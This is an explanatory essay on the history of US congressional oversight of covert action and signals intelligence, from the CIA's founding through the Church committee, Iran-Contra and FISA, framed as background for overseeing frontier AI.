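# How legislatures came to oversee secret military technologies, and what the record suggests for frontier AI

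## What does it mean for a legislature to oversee a secret technology?

Legislative oversight is the power of a legislature to learn what the executive does, to question it, and to change or stop it through legislation or funding. The U.S. Constitution does not explicitly grant this power, but Congress has long used it. In November 1791, a coalition of American Indian tribes defeated an army under General Arthur St. Clair. The House of Representatives set up a committee to find out why, and the committee asked for witnesses and papers. President Washington chose to cooperate, but only after concluding that a president could refuse to hand over papers whose disclosure would injure the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook by Congress's research staff, this episode set the precedents that presidents comply by default and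 that they may withhold some information.

The right to hold something back matters most for secret programmes. For decades American agencies intercepted communications and other electronic signals (signals intelligence) and ran operations meant to influence events abroad without revealing the government's role (covert action), with hardly any rules from Congress. In the early 2000s they began to use armed drones with similarly few rules. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are now adopting frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and legislators face the same problem.

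### The ordinary tools

Congress's strongest tool is its control over spending. The executive may spend nothing without an appropriation, so Congress can set the amount, define the purpose and forbid particular uses. An authorising committee first examines and approves a programme, and a separate appropriations committee then decides whether to fund it.

Congress can go further by passing a law, which can create an agency, abolish it, move its functions elsewhere or give it new duties. For military technology, it usually does this through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. The armed services committees of the Senate and House write it.

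The Senate can also refuse to confirm the officials a president nominates, and senators can question a future agency head about policies and plans at a confirmation hearing. Committees in both chambers hold hearings, run investigations and issue subpoenas, which compel people to testify or hand over documents. An individual legislator cannot issue a subpoena. Congress can also require an agency by law to send a report every year or whenever a particular event happens.

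### What secrecy does to them

Members of Congress do not need security clearances because their office entitles them to classified information, according to *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* by POGO, a Washington watchdog group. But they have few aides who are cleared to help them read it. Under the rules in the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), each representative and senator may have two cleared aides, and senators on a few committees, such as Armed Services, may have a third. Aides in House members' personal offices may not see sensitive compartmented information, which much of the intelligence committees' work involves.

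Legislators' entitlement to see secret files is also limited in practice. A House member from outside the intelligence committee has to ask to see its files. The chair, after consulting the senior member of the other party, can grant access to all, some or none of them, and committee rules govern whether the visitor may take notes. Members must read the material in a secure place, and many don't bother. *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, by the political scientist Amy Zegart, draws on interviews with more than eighty officials, legislators and aides. One intelligence aide guessed that fewer than half of the members came in to read.

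The material that overseers do read comes from the agencies. Mary Sturtevant, who worked for the Senate intelligence committee, wrote in 1992 that its staff were "especially reliant on information provided by the very Community we hope to oversee." *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013), a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes her at length. By her count, about a dozen full-time budget staff, spread over the relevant committees of both chambers, reviewed programmes that employed tens of thousands of people. They examined new initiatives closely but let most continuing programmes pass without scrutiny. A technology introduced as an upgrade to something Congress already funds could therefore get little review.

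Secrecy also weakens the other oversight tools. In an open confirmation hearing, a senator cannot ask about a programme whose existence is classified, and if the hearing is closed, the public never learns the answer. A subpoena has to name a witness or a document, so it is little use against a programme nobody on the committee has heard of. Agencies have a duty to report their intelligence activities, but except for covert action, the agency concerned decides which ones are reportable. Legislators also cannot raise their concerns with voters. In 2013 the Senate intelligence committee even stopped its former general counsel, Vicki Divoll, from describing on the record how the committee functioned.

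Zegart thinks secrecy only partly explains why oversight is weak. She doubts that oversight would improve much even if the executive briefed Congress immediately and fully on everything, because a briefing's value depends on the questions legislators ask. Only two of the 535 members of the 2009–2011 Congress had ever worked in an intelligence agency, whereas typically at least a third of the members of the armed services committees had military experience. Her argument is persuasive, but secrecy is hard to separate from legislators' neglect of the subject. They neglect it partly because it wins no votes, which is partly because they can't talk about it publicly.

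### Notification, and the two bodies of law

Congress has come to rely on notification as a substitute for these tools. Notification is a legal duty to tell named legislators about an activity, either before it or within a set time after it. Most notices about intelligence go to the two intelligence committees, permanent bodies that the Senate set up in 1976 and the House in 1977.

The strictest duty applies to covert action, under laws that Congress passed between 1974 and 1991. The president must make a finding, a signed decision that a particular covert action is needed, and must report it to the intelligence committees. In an emergency the written version may follow within 48 hours, but no finding can authorise something that has already happened. If the president judges that extraordinary circumstances require it, he or she may notify only the Gang of Eight, the top Democrat and Republican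 in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. After 180 days the president must either give the full committees access to the finding or explain why not.

The reporting duties for an operation depend on which part of the US Code it falls under. Title 50 governs intelligence and Title 10 governs the armed forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) sets out the differences in reporting duties.

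| Activity | Law | Who hears | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Title 50 | Intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight | After the president approves, generally before the operation |
| Other significant intelligence activity | Title 50 | Intelligence committees | Generally within 14 days of the agency's decision that it is reportable |
| Military operation to kill or capture a specific person | Title 10 | Armed services and appropriations committees | Within 48 hours of the operation |
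| Sensitive military cyber operation | Title 10 | Armed services and appropriations committees | Within 48 hours of the operation |
| Clandestine military preparation for a possible operation | Title 10 | Armed services and appropriations committees | In quarterly briefings |

Two operations that look identical on the ground can therefore require different notices, sent to different people at different times. The law exempts "traditional military activities" from the covert action rules without defining the phrase, which gives the Pentagon room to choose which rules to follow. House legislators complained in a 2009 report that the Pentagon labelled secret intelligence-gathering as battlefield preparation on "the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation." As a result, the intelligence committees often missed the activity, and the defence committees had no jurisdiction over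 intelligence work as such.

Some classified programmes, called special access programmes, are open only to people who have the usual clearance and are also on a named list. Senators may not keep material from these programmes in their own offices.

### Told, able to check, able to stop

It helps to distinguish three levels of oversight: being told about an activity, being able to check what one is told, and being able to stop the activity. A notice provides only the first, because it gives a legislator a claim but no way to find out whether the claim is complete or to halt the activity.

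Being told is the lowest of these, and legislators have not always wanted even that. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, tried to give Senator John Stennis, a leading overseer of the agency, a full account of its operations abroad. Stennis cut him off with "I don't want to know!" (Loch Johnson, *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, 2003).

To check an agency, a legislature needs a source of facts that the agency does not control, such as original documents, technically competent staff, or auditors. For most of government, Congress can use its audit arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). But when Zegart wrote in 2011, the GAO had been unable to audit the CIA and many other intelligence agencies for more than forty years. About a thousand GAO employees held top secret clearances, but only 73 could see compartmented intelligence.

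A committee that knows about a secret programme may still lack the votes to stop it. In 2004 Senator John D. Rockefeller IV revealed on the Senate floor that the intelligence committee had twice voted, with support from both parties, to cancel a classified satellite programme. Its price had reportedly grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, and the satellite could take pictures only by day and in clear weather. The appropriations committees overruled the intelligence committee and kept funding it. The intelligence committees' power over covert action is similarly limited, because they learn of a finding after the president has approved it and the president does not need their consent. A member who objects can try to persuade the president or try to cut the funding without telling most colleagues why.

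### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, by the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), argued that Congress neglects oversight less than it seems to. The paper distinguished two styles of oversight. In police patrol oversight, Congress inspects a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to find and deter violations. In fire alarm oversight, Congress relies on others to report problems. It sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups see what agencies decide, object, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

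In *Introduction to the American Political Process*, the political scientist Asya Magazinnik explains to students that the argument for alarms starts from legislators' self-interest. Legislators want re-election, so they want credit for fixing problems and as little blame as possible. Patrols take time, much of it spent on matters no constituent cares about. With alarms, the people affected do the watching, and they bring legislators grievances they will be grateful to have resolved. Legislators should therefore prefer alarms, and agencies should stay fairly accountable, since alarms take Congress almost no effort.

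But Johnson cites counts by another political scientist, Joel Aberbach, suggesting that patrols became more common than alarms in later Congresses, at least in domestic policy.

The 2014 scandal over veterans' hospitals shows an alarm working. Patients waited far too long for care, and some died on the waiting lists. Journalists and the department's inspector general reported it, and Congress investigated and legislated. All of this depended on people who could see the harm, such as patients who knew their appointments had never come. People whose messages an agency intercepts usually don't know it, so they cannot complain, join a group or sue. Zegart told an interviewer, Farrell, that on intelligence "Congress is on its own." Think tanks and interest groups, which give Congress information in other fields, are mostly shut out of this one.

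If legislators rely on outsiders to watch agencies because patrols take a lot of effort and earn little thanks, they have no new reason to patrol when secrecy removes those outsiders. The 1984 argument therefore predicts that legislators will neglect a secret programme, even though it predicts accountability for a veterans' hospital.

Alarms still go off. An article in E-International Relations counts among them the interrogation of terrorism suspects, drone killings and the revelations about the National Security Agency (the main US signals intelligence agency). Brookings' *When Congress Checks Out* describes congressional oversight of foreign policy in general as mostly hearings after a scandal or crisis, and says there was never a golden era. But Congress did not set up these alarms, which depend on a leaker willing to break the rules or a reporter who gets lucky.

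### Four dates and two lags

If exposure alerts legislatures to problems in secret programmes as alarm boxes do elsewhere, a fair comparison between technologies must record when each was exposed. Four dates are enough for each technology: its first use, its public exposure, the first binding oversight rule, and the start of a standing body with a permanent duty to oversee it. The comparison uses two intervals between these dates.

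- Deployment lag = the date of the first binding rule or standing body, whichever came earlier, minus the date of first use.
- Disclosure lag = the date of the law or committee that answered the exposure, minus the date of the exposure.

Suppose an agency first uses a device in year 0, a newspaper reveals it in year 10, and Congress passes a reporting law in year 12 and sets up a committee in year 13. The deployment lag, from first use to the law, is twelve years, and the disclosure lag, from the newspaper report to the law, is two. This pattern would suggest that legislators can act fairly fast once the public knows, and that most of the delay comes before disclosure. If a binding rule comes before any exposure, there is no disclosure lag, which makes the case interesting.

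Choosing the dates requires judgement. Congress passed its first covert action law in December 1974, amid newspaper reports of CIA spying at home, but the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* attributes the law to operations in Chile and Southeast Asia that the executive had kept from Congress. The lag could therefore be measured from either exposure. The lags also measure only speed, so the deployment lag ends whether a law lets Congress stop the programme or only obliges an agency to send a notice.

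Signals intelligence, covert action and armed drones are useful cases because in each the government first acted in secret, the public found out, and Congress then did something that historians can date. Choosing cases this way leaves out technologies that never came to light, and it tends to make scandal look necessary for oversight. Nuclear weapons, military cyber operations and the experience of other parliaments are a partial check, since they may show that rules can be made without a scandal.

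Covert action differs from the other cases because it is more a practice than a technology. The law defines it by the government's intention to hide its role, whatever the instrument, so a propaganda campaign, a drone strike or a piece of malware can all qualify. It belongs with the other cases because Congress developed the presidential finding and Gang of Eight notification for covert action, and legislators later had to decide whether those rules applied to drones and then to cyber weapons.

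## How did Congress come to oversee covert action?

When Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947, it had no plan for secret operations abroad. Under the National Security Act, the agency was to collect and analyse intelligence and perform "other functions and duties" that the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defence policy, might assign. By 1948 the CIA was covertly supporting non-communist parties in Italy's elections. Congress funded this and much of the covert action that followed, but it passed no law on covert action until December 1974, about twenty-six years after those elections.

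### The informal years

In the meantime, the armed services and appropriations committees in each chamber watched the CIA through small subcommittees. The committee chairs ran these and picked a few colleagues they trusted to serve on them. Only ten or twelve legislators at a time had access to the agency's information, according to Snider's *The Agency and the Hill*, which the CIA published in 2008. The Senate Armed Services subcommittee met once in 1951. The subcommittees typically kept no transcripts, and since they had nowhere to store secret papers, members gave even their own notes to the CIA for safekeeping.

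Congress showed little interest in overseeing the CIA. "We couldn't get them to sit still and listen," recalled Walter Pforzheimer, the agency's legislative counsel. Allen Dulles, the director from 1953 to 1961, kept asking the subcommittees to meet more often, partly because he feared that their inactivity would strengthen the case for reform. Snider found no document showing that the CIA consulted the subcommittees about its attempts to overthrow the governments of Iran (1953), Guatemala (1954) and Indonesia (1957), though he thinks their leaders probably heard about them afterwards.

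The CIA's early overseers in Congress wanted it to fight communism and preferred not to hear much about how. The agency wasn't necessarily deceiving them. The historian David Barrett found that senior members urged the early directors to do more covert action, and in a review of Barrett's book, Snider accepted that these supposed "dark ages" of oversight were more complicated than people had thought.

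Mike Mansfield, a first-term Democratic senator from Montana, tried to change this in July 1953 by proposing a joint House-Senate committee to oversee the CIA. He modelled it on the joint committee that oversaw atomic energy, which had a professional staff. The proposal died in committee that year and again in 1954. His third version, in 1955, attracted 35 cosponsors from both parties, and the Senate Rules Committee endorsed it. President Eisenhower lobbied against it, calling intelligence operations "too sensitive for Congress to take up." Dulles warned him that foreign sources would stop passing on secrets if a permanent congressional staff could investigate the agency.

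In the floor debate, Mansfield asked Leverett Saltonstall, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, how often its subcommittee heard from the CIA. Saltonstall said at least twice a year. He added that the difficulty with asking questions was that he might obtain "information which I personally would rather not have." On 11 April 1956 the Senate rejected Mansfield's proposal by 59 votes to 27. Ten of its cosponsors voted against it, according to the Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026).

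Mansfield had lost to the committee chairs as much as to the president. The chairs had power over every other senator's bills and did not want to share oversight of the CIA. While they kept their posts, even a public disaster changed little. In April 1961, Fidel Castro's forces defeated a CIA-trained army of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. Several legislators again called for a joint committee, without success. Awkwardly for Congress, Dulles had described the plan to two House subcommittees beforehand. Of the legislators known to have heard about it in advance, only Senator William Fulbright left a record of objecting. Mansfield, by then majority leader, told the press that it was no time for an investigation.

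### Chile and the first law

By 1971 the CIA's protectors in Congress were dying or retiring, and the Vietnam War had made younger members suspicious of the executive. John Stennis, who now chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, still deferred to the agency. After another senator disclosed the CIA's long secret war in Laos, Stennis said that if you wanted an intelligence agency, you had to "shut your eyes some and take what is coming." His CIA subcommittee did not meet that year.

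The operation that broke the old arrangement was in Chile. In 1970 President Nixon ordered the CIA to keep Salvador Allende, a Marxist, from becoming president. The agency ran a propaganda campaign against him. When he nevertheless won the most votes, it tried to arrange a military coup before Chile's legislature could confirm him. CIA records give no sign that the agency told its overseers about either effort. Allende took office, and died when Chile's armed forces overthrew him in September 1973. (Senate investigators later looked hard for a CIA role in that coup and could not establish one.)

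In April 1974, CIA director William Colby described the propaganda campaign to a House subcommittee in a closed session. He told only its chair, Lucien Nedzi, about the attempted coup. Representative Michael Harrington, who was not on the subcommittee, used a House rule to read the transcript and described its main points to the press.

Some of the bills that followed would have abolished covert action, but Congress passed a milder measure from Senator Harold Hughes and Representative Leo Ryan. Their amendment to a foreign aid bill barred spending on a CIA covert action unless the president found it important to national security. It also required the president to give "timely notice" to six committees: armed services, appropriations and foreign affairs in each chamber. President Ford signed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment on 30 December 1974, within months of Harrington's disclosure.

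Under Hughes-Ryan, the finding made the president take responsibility for a covert action, so it was harder for him to keep his role off the record. When Senate investigators later examined CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, they found no document in which Eisenhower or Kennedy authorised an assassination, but they concluded that the agency had believed it was following the wishes of the highest levels of government.

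The new notices soon helped end a covert action. In July 1975 Ford signed a finding to increase support for two factions fighting for control of Angola. Dick Clark, one of the senators briefed on it, travelled to Africa and learned that South Africa's apartheid government was backing one of those factions. He began to wonder whether the CIA was more deeply involved than it had told him. Congress passed his ban on funds for the operation, and Ford signed it in February 1976. It was the first time Congress had ended a covert action by cutting off its funds. The notice mattered because Clark checked it and because newspapers were reporting the South African connection at the same time. Congress repealed the ban in 1985.

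### The Church and Pike committees

On 22 December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on the antiwar movement inside the United States and kept files on as many as 10,000 Americans. Both chambers had already passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, but the article led to the end of the subcommittee system.

Many of the activities Hersh described appeared in the "Family Jewels," a 693-page internal file on CIA misconduct that the agency had compiled in 1973. Colby had told four of his overseers about the file that year. Three took his word that the abuses were over, and the fourth, Nedzi, read the file but took no further action.

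On 27 January 1975, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up a special committee to investigate how far any federal agency had engaged in "illegal, improper, or unethical activities." Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, chaired the panel of six Democrats and five Republicans, none of whom had led the old CIA subcommittees. The inquiry lasted fifteen months and was on a new scale. The Senate Historical Office's short history, *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*, gives a peak staff of 150, some 800 witnesses and 110,000 documents.

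Church's staff read files and questioned officers, whereas earlier overseers had listened to a director talk. Langston (2015), in *Rediscovering Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, argues that the Ford White House had reason to cooperate because it feared a court fight that would settle how far Congress's investigative powers reached.

The committee reported that the CIA had run more than 900 major covert action projects and several thousand smaller ones between 1961 and 1975. Three-quarters of them had received no review outside the agency. American officials had started plots to kill Castro and the Congolese leader Patrice Lumumba. Castro survived, and the committee did not find that the CIA had killed Lumumba, who died at the hands of a Congolese group. At home, the CIA had opened mail and tested drugs on people without their knowledge, the FBI had worked to discredit Martin Luther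 King Jr., and the National Security Agency had collected Americans' telegrams.

In its final report, in April 1976, Church's committee judged the CIA generally responsive to executive direction, rejecting Church's earlier public comparison of the agency to a "rogue elephant." This finding was arguably more troubling, because it meant that tighter presidential control would not have prevented the abuses. The committee wanted to keep covert action, but only for exceptional cases. Church thought the most important of its 96 recommendations was to create a permanent Senate committee on intelligence.

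The House inquiry similarly found that the CIA was "utterly responsive to the instructions of the President." It also found that covert actions were often irregularly approved and sloppily run. Few legislators took notice, because the inquiry had collapsed by then.

The House put Nedzi in charge of its inquiry in February 1975, but in June the *New York Times* revealed that he had known about the Family Jewels for a year or more. His fellow Democrats rebelled, and the committee never held a hearing. In July the House started again under Otis Pike of New York. Pike concentrated on what intelligence cost and whether the agencies had predicted major events, and held 28 days of public hearings in about six months. He fought constantly with the White House over documents. He had little reason to seek agreement between the parties, because eight of the committee's nine Democrats were liberals whom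 others saw as hostile to the agencies, and three of its four Republicans had opposed the inquiry from the start.

In January 1976 the Pike committee's staff gave the CIA one day to comment on a 338-page draft report. The committee then approved the report for release without the security review it had promised the executive. The full House voted 246 to 124 to suppress the report, but someone leaked it, and the *Village Voice* printed it in February. The House ethics committee made every member of Pike's committee testify but never found the source. Snider's account, which criticizes Pike's manner, was published by the CIA and may be biased. Even so, by breaking its promise about the review, the committee gave opponents of oversight an example to cite.

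### Two permanent committees

The Senate's old guard resisted. In April 1976 the Rules Committee voted 5 to 4 to replace the proposed intelligence committee with a temporary one that would study whether a permanent one was needed. Mansfield, in his last year in the Senate, had a small group of senators work out a compromise. The new committee would have sole authority over legislation for the CIA, but would share authority over military intelligence with Armed Services and over the FBI with Judiciary. The Senate approved the compromise on 19 May 1976, about seventeen months after Hersh's article. The House, still resentful over the Pike inquiry, took fourteen months longer to set up its own committee.

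| | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Vote to create it | 72 to 22, May 1976 | 227 to 171, July 1977 |
| Members | 15 | 13 |
| Party balance | Majority always ahead by one seat | In proportion to the House (nine Democrats, four Republicans at first) |
| Seats for other committees | Two each for Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary | Some members from the equivalent House committees |
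| Longest service | Eight years | Six years |
| When the chair is away | A vice chair from the minority presides | The next member of the majority presides |
| Staff | One staff for both parties, about 50 within two years | Separate party staffs, 20 in all within two years |
| Yearly budget bill | Covers intelligence except tactical military intelligence | Covers tactical military intelligence too |

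The reserved seats were partly a concession to the older committees. The term limit was meant to stop members from growing too close to the agencies and becoming, in Senator Abraham Ribicoff's words, "apologists for the intelligence apparatus." The senators seem not to have considered how much experience the limit would remove. By 1984 nine or ten members were about to leave the Senate committee at once, and Barry Goldwater, its chair, complained that the work took far more knowledge than anyone had expected in 1976. He could not persuade his own committee to ask for a change to the limit.

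The committees had regular leverage over the CIA because they had to authorise its spending each year, line by line if they chose. From 1978 they did this through an annual intelligence bill. The appropriations committees still provided the funds, which were hidden in the defence budget.

The Senate also wrote a rule for disclosing secrets. If the committee voted to publish information that the executive wanted to keep classified, it had to tell the president, who had five days to object. If he did, the committee could ask the full Senate to decide. The House adopted a similar procedure. Church's committee had no such procedure to follow in late 1975, when it published its report on assassination plots over Ford's objections.

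The committees and the CIA settled on a routine for covert action in which the director told the committees as soon as possible after the president signed a finding, then briefed them on the operation. Daniel Inouye, the Senate committee's first chair, wanted to be told "before irrevocable actions are taken," because objections would be of little use afterwards.

### Fewer people to tell

The two new committees joined the six in Hughes-Ryan, so the executive now had to report each covert action to eight committees. The CIA thought this was unworkable, and it had some evidence that briefing committees led to leaks. In November 1975 Colby had told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in closed session that the United States was arming factions in Angola, and the *New York Times* reported his testimony the next day. In 1978 the CIA's deputy director, Frank Carlucci, told the House committee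 that Hughes-Ryan had left the agency's covert action capability "moribund." He objected partly because the law required a presidential finding for even the smallest operation. The committees responded by accepting general findings for routine, low-risk work.

The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 cut the number of committees told of covert actions from eight to two. None of the six committees that were no longer told objected in public. A former staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said the briefings had been cursory and the few people who heard them had been forbidden to talk, which made those people "established eunuchs."

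In return the committees got broader rights. The law now required agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed," to tell them about significant activities in advance, to report illegal activities and major failures, and to hand over documents on request. If the president gave no advance notice of a covert action, he had to inform the committees "in a timely fashion," which the Act did not define, and explain the delay.

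According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, the Act also created the option of telling only the Gang of Eight. The idea grew out of two operations in Iran. In January 1980 a CIA team disguised as a film crew brought out six American diplomats who were hiding with Canadian colleagues in Tehran, and in April a military mission to free the hostages in the US embassy failed. The Carter administration told no committee about either operation until it was over. Most members understood why, but Birch Bayh, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought somebody in Congress should have known and suggested notifying a smaller group.

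### Iran-Contra

Ronald Reagan's CIA director, William Casey, used covert action far more aggressively, above all in Nicaragua, where the CIA backed rebels known as the contras against the left-wing Sandinista government. In December 1982 Congress passed the first of the Boland amendments, named after Edward Boland, chair of the House intelligence committee. This amendment barred the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money to overthrow Nicaragua's government. In April 1984 the press reported that the CIA had helped to mine Nicaragua's harbours. Casey insisted that he had told both committees. Goldwater and the Senate committee's vice chair, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, said that if he had mentioned it at all, he had not drawn attention to it. Casey apologised and agreed that each finding would come with a paper describing the specific activities it covered and their risks. That October Congress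 barred any agency involved in intelligence from supporting the contras' war.

The White House then bypassed both the funding rule and the notice rule. In January 1986 Reagan signed a finding that authorised the CIA to support arms sales to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in the Middle East. He directed that Congress not be told. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the National Security Council staff, ran the sales and used some of the profits to supply the contras.

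The committees by now had staff, budgets and a legal right to timely notice, but they heard nothing about the finding for ten months. The Lebanese magazine *Al Shiraa* exposed the arms sales on 3 November 1986. Later that month the attorney general announced that money from the sales had gone to the contras. The House and Senate set up special committees, which held 40 days of joint public hearings. North testified that he and Casey had planned to use arms profits to fund a private organisation that would carry out covert actions worldwide without involving Congress. Casey had died, and nobody could confirm North's account. If the plan had worked, Congress would have lost its strongest tool, control over funding, because the operations would not have needed appropriations.

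In 1987 the special committees recommended that presidents notify Congress within 48 hours of approving a finding, without exception. The Pike committee had proposed a similar limit in 1976. The Reagan and Bush administrations refused to accept a fixed deadline. The Justice Department argued that the president's constitutional powers gave him "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to notify, and the White House said that such a deadline could constrain a future president in a crisis.

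The escape from Tehran is the best example for the executive's side. It took longer than two days to prepare, so a strict rule would have required the executive to tell legislators while six people's lives depended on secrecy. Some critics of oversight go further. Townley (2018) notes in *Spies, Civil Liberties, and the Senate* that former secretary of state Henry Kissinger blamed the reforms of the 1970s for the failure to prevent the attacks of September 2001.

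But the arms sales show how badly a president could use such discretion. The president kept them secret from the committees but not from Iran's government, which was buying the weapons, and the leak came from Beirut. A 48-hour rule would not have slowed an urgent operation either, because the 48 hours would begin only after the president approved it, and Congress had no veto. The argument about speed is therefore weaker than the argument about leaks, and the 1980 Act already addressed leaks by letting the president notify only the Gang of Eight.

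### What the 1991 law settled

The dispute lasted almost four years, and the president vetoed one bill that Congress had passed. In the meantime, Congress gave the CIA a more independent inspector general in 1989. The president appoints the inspector general and the Senate confirms the appointment. According to the Congressional Research Service, the inspector general must keep the intelligence committees informed of serious problems. The office was a source of information inside the agency that the director did not fully control.

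The law that passed in 1991, nearly five years after the exposure, required written findings and banned retroactive ones. A finding must also name any other agency, private party or foreign government taking part, and cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or American law. These rules address much of what North and Casey had done. On the timing of notice to Congress, though, legislators settled for the old phrase "in a timely fashion." The report that accompanied the law interpreted this as "within a few days," but presidents continued to claim a constitutional right to wait longer. The law's only 48-hour limit is for writing down an emergency finding.

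The 1991 law was also the first to define covert action, and its definition excluded intelligence-gathering and "traditional" diplomatic and military activities, among other things.

The report that accompanied the law explains what the negotiators meant by "traditional military activities." An operation qualifies if a US military commander directs it, it relates to hostilities that are under way or anticipated, and the government's role in the overall operation is apparent or will be acknowledged. Hostilities count as anticipated once the president or the defence secretary has approved planning for them. Soldiers could therefore carry out a secret sabotage mission before a war without a finding if the United States intended to acknowledge its part in the war itself.

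## How did Congress come to oversee signals intelligence?

Congress took even longer to regulate signals intelligence than covert action. In August 1945 the US Army began collecting copies of international telegrams from the companies that carried them, and no statute limited this kind of interception until October 1978. Measured only to the creation of the Senate's permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, the deployment lag was still almost thirty-one years. The 1978 law held for about two decades, but after the attacks of September 2001 the president secretly bypassed it, and the public learned of this from a newspaper.

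### Telegrams and watch lists

President Truman created the National Security Agency (NSA), which took over the telegram collection, through a secret memorandum he signed on 24 October 1952. Congress had no part in it. The CIA, by contrast, had a founding statute that legislators could read and debate. When Congress did pass a law about the NSA, in 1959, it allowed the agency to withhold its organisation, its activities and the names of its staff from the public.

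The telegram programme, codenamed SHAMROCK, grew out of wartime censorship. When the war ended, the army asked RCA, ITT and Western Union to keep supplying copies of international cables. The companies worried that this was illegal. In 1947 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, assured executives that they would not be prosecuted while that administration was in office, and his successor repeated the assurance in 1949.

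At first the companies supplied paper tapes and microfilm, and staff sorted them by hand to find foreign messages. In the 1960s RCA and ITT switched to magnetic tape. The NSA copied the reels, and its computers could then search the messages for a particular name. This change let the NSA pick out individual Americans without needing a vote in Congress. The NSA estimated that its analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month in the programme's last two or three years. Defence secretary James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, when Senate investigators were already asking about it.

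In the early 1960s the NSA kept a watch list that included Americans travelling to Cuba and people who might threaten the president. In 1967 the army asked whether foreign governments were behind protests and riots at home, and the NSA began adding antiwar and civil rights activists to the list. The names came from other agencies, including the FBI, the CIA, the Secret Service and the federal drugs bureau. Analysts searched international communications for these names and reported what they found. In 1969 the NSA gave the work a codename, MINARET, and a charter that required staff to keep the agency's name off the reports.

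No judge reviewed the NSA's MINARET watch list, which held about 1,650 Americans between 1967 and 1973. The agency issued about 3,900 reports from it. The list included Martin Luther King Jr. and the actress Jane Fonda. Records declassified in 2013 showed that it also included two senators, Frank Church and Howard Baker, who both later sat on the committee that exposed MINARET.

MINARET also ended without action by Congress. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled, in a bombing suspect's case, that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups for security reasons. The next year Attorney General Elliot Richardson concluded that the watch list was now legally doubtful, and the NSA's new director, General Lew Allen, closed it.

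### Exposure in 1975

The public first learned of both programmes from Church's committee, according to the Senate Historical Office. On 29 October 1975 Allen became the first NSA director to testify in public. He described the watch list but did not discuss SHAMROCK. The Ford administration and two of the committee's Republicans, John Tower and Barry Goldwater, objected to revealing SHAMROCK. On 6 November Church read the committee's account of it into the record anyway and named the companies.

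The House inquiries had a harder time. An in-house NSA history, *The Time Of Investigations, Part 2 of 2*, says the Pike committee's staff presumed guilt from the start. In September 1975 the committee published a CIA report on the 1973 Middle East war containing the phrase "and greater communications security." Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was furious because he thought the phrase revealed that the United States was listening to communications in the region. President Ford temporarily cut off the executive branch's contact with the committee over alleged leaks.

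Bella Abzug, a New York Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on government information, led the longest investigation of the NSA. Her staff refused to sign the oath that the agency required for access to its secrets, so the two sides fought over subpoenas. President Ford claimed executive privilege, the right to withhold information, over the telegraph companies' records, but some company executives testified anyway. One NSA official appeared in open session and, on the advice of Pentagon lawyers, declined to answer most questions. The subcommittee cited him for contempt, but Jack Brooks, who chaired the full committee, did not enforce the citation. The hearings ended when Abzug ran for the Senate.

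The NSA history is plainly hostile to Abzug, and the agency is not a neutral judge of its critics. But the history acknowledges that her recommendations resembled those of Church and Pike. Her subpoenas depended on the chairman's backing, and Brooks sided with the agency in several disputes.

By the same account, the press was easier on the NSA than on the CIA because reporters were more interested in the CIA's poisons and assassination plots. Members of Congress, too, would rather be photographed with a CIA gadget than with an intercepted message. The NSA officials who had dealt with the inquiries reportedly had a lapel pin made for themselves showing an Idaho potato with a pike through it, a reference to Senator Frank Church of Idaho and Representative Otis Pike, who led the inquiries.

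### The 1978 Act

The executive branch tightened its own rules first. In February 1976 President Ford issued an order that barred the NSA from intercepting communications to or from the United States, or those of Americans abroad, except under lawful procedures approved by the attorney general. In May the agency issued a directive on how its staff must handle Americans' communications. A later president could have withdrawn either the order or the directive without Congress's approval.

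The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which President Carter signed in October 1978, was harder to undo. It created a special court of seven sitting federal judges, chosen by the chief justice, and a second court to hear appeals. To wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes, the government now had to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent, and that the target was using, or about to use, the phone line or other facility to be tapped. The Act reflected the Supreme Court's 1972 ruling as well as the scandals (Donohue, 2021).

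The Act required the attorney general to inform the intelligence committees fully, twice a year, about surveillance conducted under it. The attorney general also had to give Congress a public annual report on how many applications the court had received, granted, changed and refused. The committees could thus compare the executive's account with these numbers, though not with the applications themselves.

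The court hears only the government's side. The Act also left most of the NSA's collection abroad to presidential orders, and at first it did not cover physical searches. Donohue notes that the Justice Department carried out such searches without warrants during the Act's first two years. Congress put them under the court's authority in 1994.

### Told, and unable to do anything

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries without going to the court, if the agency believed that one party was linked to terrorism. The NSA also began to collect bulk records of Americans' calls and internet messages, which showed who had contacted whom and when. Under the 1978 Act, its own procedures and the ordinary wiretap laws were the exclusive means for such surveillance, but Bush's lawyers argued that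 his powers as commander in chief overrode the Act.

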